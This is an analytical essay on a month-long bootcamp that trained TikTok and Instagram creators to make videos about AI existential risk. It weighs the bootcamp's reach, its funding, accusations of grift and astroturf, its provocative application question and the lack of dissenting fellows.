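Fernandez nearly dropped the project before it launched. He describes one and possibly two acts of political violence against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his family over the weekend of April 10, 2026. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, he condemns the violence and says that one attacker seemed to hold views quite similar to those Fernandez wanted to spread. He told Aella that he might quit and try to talk her out of the project too. After eight hours of thought, he decided that they should run the bootcamp once and see how it went.

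He describes people like himself as promoters of a "mass moral panic". He thinks the danger is real, but so did the people who warned against Dungeons & Dragons in the 1980s, and he wants to follow rules that would have helped them notice their mistake. So it bothered him that the bootcamp's videos would probably be less careful, on average, than those from established AI safety groups. He accepted this because careful videos mostly reach the same people as LessWrong, whom he describes as largely male, technical and around 30.

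Fernandez treats this as a trade-off between how many people a video reaches and how well they think afterwards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful video reaches 10,000 people and misleads 2% of them, while a catchier one reaches a million and misleads 20%. The catchier video informs about 790,000 more people and misleads about 200,000 more. It is the better video unless misleading one person does more than about four times as much harm as informing one person does good.

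The sum leaves out an objection that Fernandez raises himself. Sceptics tend to judge a cause by the average argument they hear for it, because they don't have time to look for the best one. Many weak videos could make the careful ones less persuasive. He finds this reasonable but too clever to outweigh the simple case for telling people about a danger they all face. He seems to dismiss it a bit too quickly, since the objection is about whether the videos would work, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

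He planned to correct fellows who got facts wrong, explain again if they were careless, and eventually disown anyone who kept doing it. He would not tolerate incitement to violence. Aella told the Standard, "We care about accuracy. I would not just accept anybody." But as Winsome Marketing points out, a daily deadline can make accuracy harder. A fellow who has to post before midnight has little time to check a claim about how AI works.

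### What the month produced

The biggest success on AI came from Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator. His TikTok correcting misinformation about how much water data centres use got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, and he followed it with a second video that added nuance. Transformer notes that an influential long essay by Andy Masley on the same subject got 452 likes. However, likes on TikTok and Substack aren't really comparable.

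It's less clear how much the bootcamp contributed. NessAiver arrived skilled enough to pass for a mentor, so he might have made the same video without attending. The video also defended AI against a common complaint. It may have left viewers better informed, but there is no reason to think it made them more worried about extinction.

Avalon Warren is closer to what the organizers wanted. She had more than 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, and before the bootcamp she mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. Around the end of the month she posted about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Her followers hadn't followed her for AI news, so she could reach people whom MIRI probably can't. One post doesn't show that she will keep posting about AI, or that her followers cared.

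Most fellows had no viral video. The most viewed video on the bootcamp's feed was a joke about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend.

One measure of success, which keltan suggested, was getting more views per dollar than advertising would have. If a thousand views cost $10 in advertising, $800,000 would buy 80 million. NessAiver's hit would supply less than a tenth of that, and the other videos would have to supply the rest. Advertising may well have been cheaper, at least for views of videos about AI. But people probably watch a creator they like more attentively than they watch an advertisement.

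After the bootcamp ended, keltan said it had mainly helped by finding "highly valuable people" nobody had noticed before and putting them to work on the problem. This benefit is much harder to check than views, and it will depend on what the fellows do over the next few years.

The organizers hadn't yet done a full review when Transformer published its article, although their website already had a button to apply for next time. It's unclear whether they have since finished the review, what the month cost in the end, or when a second round might happen. Fernandez had said beforehand that he was open to the bootcamp not being worth repeating.

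A review could start by surveying the fellows. *a statistical analysis of inkhaven*, a LessWrong post about a writing program at Lighthaven, reports participants' ratings and comments on topics such as stress and exhaustion, along with changes for next time, such as an earlier daily deadline. But a survey of fellows wouldn't measure the videos' effect on viewers. To test that, the organizers could show the videos to a random half of a group of ordinary people, then ask the whole group about AI a month later.

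### Was it a grift, or astroturf?

When applications opened, Marc Andreessen shared the link on X and called the core of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money." Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies and would lose money if governments stopped AI development. A couple of weeks earlier, a16z had finished its own eight-week bootcamp for content creators in San Francisco.

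His conflict of interest doesn't make him wrong, but "dark money" usually means political spending by hidden donors, and two of the bootcamp's funders are known by name. "Grift" suggests that the organizers were taking money dishonestly, but the post as Transformer quotes it gives no evidence of that. His point about accountability is stronger, because outsiders can't see the final accounts. In his essay, Fernandez says he and Aella are so publicly disreputable that they will never take money from Anthropic, which should help show that they aren't for sale.

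A related charge is that the bootcamp was astroturf, a campaign that rich backers fund and present as a grassroots movement. Most fellows and organizers shrugged when the reporter raised it. A fellow named Camden said, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." Another fellow, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed resources, and that they do well because people connect with their work, whoever paid for it.

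Wyn's reply works better for music than for politics. It doesn't matter much who paid for a song you like, but you might trust a warning about AI less if you knew the speaker had spent a month as the guest of people who campaign on the subject. A fellow who told viewers about the bootcamp would have largely answered the criticism. Being free to post about anything, or to disagree, also makes fellows less like paid spokespeople.

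### The cow question

The application form required people to say whether, if they had to have sex with a cow, they would prefer it dead or alive, and why. Gazetteer SF built its article around this question and distrusted the hosts in general. Its writer found Aella's public worldview "rife with rationalist cruelty" and wondered about having two self-described edgelords, people who enjoy shocking others, as "wardens for 30 days". Despite these doubts, the writer applied to spend a few days there, and also thought some of the hostility came from trolls who dislike a woman writing openly about sex.

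According to keltan, the question let people rule themselves out beforehand instead of getting a shock when they arrived. Fernandez told Transformer that it showed applicants the bootcamp had no PR or HR department. He also said many people who worry about AI had begged him to remove it. In his essay, he says the question reassured him more than almost anything else, because it made plain that the bootcamp was his and Aella's project, with their personalities on display, rather than a generic campaign by AI safety advocates.

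The question probably put some people off, but they may have been the wrong ones. The bootcamp needed creators with ordinary audiences, and some of them would have closed the page. The question also didn't address the worry about wardens, because warning people that a place has no HR department doesn't help a fellow who has a problem with one of the hosts. Fernandez said he had written a conduct policy, which he declined to share, and mentioned an unnamed community health lead.

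One evening that month, the bootcamp had a "torture potluck", where people sampled unpleasant experiences that others had brought. Volunteers lined up for waterboarding, which was brought by two people who weren't fellows. It was consensual and nobody got hurt, but Fernandez said that the organizers found out only afterwards, which suggests that they had limited oversight of their own event. All of the dozen or more fellows whom the reporter asked said they were having an unusually great time, but people who wouldn't enjoy the bootcamp had probably either not applied or already left.

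### Can it reach people who don't already agree?

CJ the X once told a MIRI retreat that "everyone hates you guys", and gave Transformer a more careful version of the complaint. In CJ's view, the bootcamp's founders object to almost nothing short of AI killing everyone, so they have no villain and no moral argument. The left might listen to an attack on billionaires, and the right to a defence of the family. CJ suspects that without such an argument, the bootcamp can only reach people who already agree with its founders.

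Warren's followers are a partial counterexample to the complaint, since they came for fashion. The national polls also complicate it, because most Americans already worry about extinction but few make AI a political priority. The bootcamp may need to make people care more about a risk they already half believe in. CJ's advice would still apply, because anger gets people to act.

But Fernandez is afraid of anger. He writes that content goes viral when it stirs emotion, particularly moral outrage, and he had just seen someone attack Altman. A campaign with a villain might reach more people but also produce more attackers. He and CJ really disagree about how much of that risk to accept, and the bootcamp's results can't settle that.

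Some fellows felt the problem themselves. Becca, an opera singer, went to a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race and said she "felt the ick so much". Many of the posters there came from the bootcamp, and one carried a demand for the return of "our glorious transhumanist future". That slogan would puzzle someone worried about losing their job. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that broadening its base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants. CJ thinks the organizers may not be "willing to let go of being right" and so doubts that they would let newcomers change the message.

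### Why did nobody argue the other side?

Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow to make videos against taking the risk seriously, if that felt right to them. The reporter saw no such video among the hundreds. Social pressure is one explanation, and Fernandez raised it before the reporter did. He said fellows who think he or Aella is cool will always have some incentive to agree with them. The fellows were also living in the hosts' venue, and Yudkowsky was dropping in.

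Another explanation is that the fellows mostly agreed before they came. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella. One person planned to end a ride across the country at the bootcamp, and their web page, *bike trip*, already recommended PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the race to build more powerful AI. Sceptical fellows may also have preferred to post about something else.

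Chance could also explain some of the silence. If 20 fellows posted about whether AI might kill everyone, and each had a one-in-ten chance of arguing that it won't, there would be a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of them did. The silence is therefore only weak evidence of pressure or selection.

The organizers could easily learn more. Their application asked, "What's your take on AI?", so they know roughly what fellows thought, or were willing to say, before they arrived. They could ask the fellows again anonymously, and also ask the applicants they turned away. If the fellows had become much more worried and the other applicants hadn't, the month at Lighthaven would be the likely cause, though the change could have come from good arguments as well as from pressure.

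Critics such as Gazetteer SF treat Aella as typical of rationalist culture, and some of what happened at the bootcamp fits that culture's reputation. The founders welcomed a mentor who tells them everyone hates them, let a reporter wander around, and published their own doubts. But most of the fellows weren't rationalists, and many people who share the founders' fears wanted the cow question gone. The Frame Fellowship, a similar Bay Area bootcamp, has a website so polished that it reminded Transformer's reporter of an OpenAI product launch. The provocation seems to have come mostly from Aella and Fernandez. The 60 people who moved in liked it enough to join, so they can't show how other rationalists behave or how the public would react to them.
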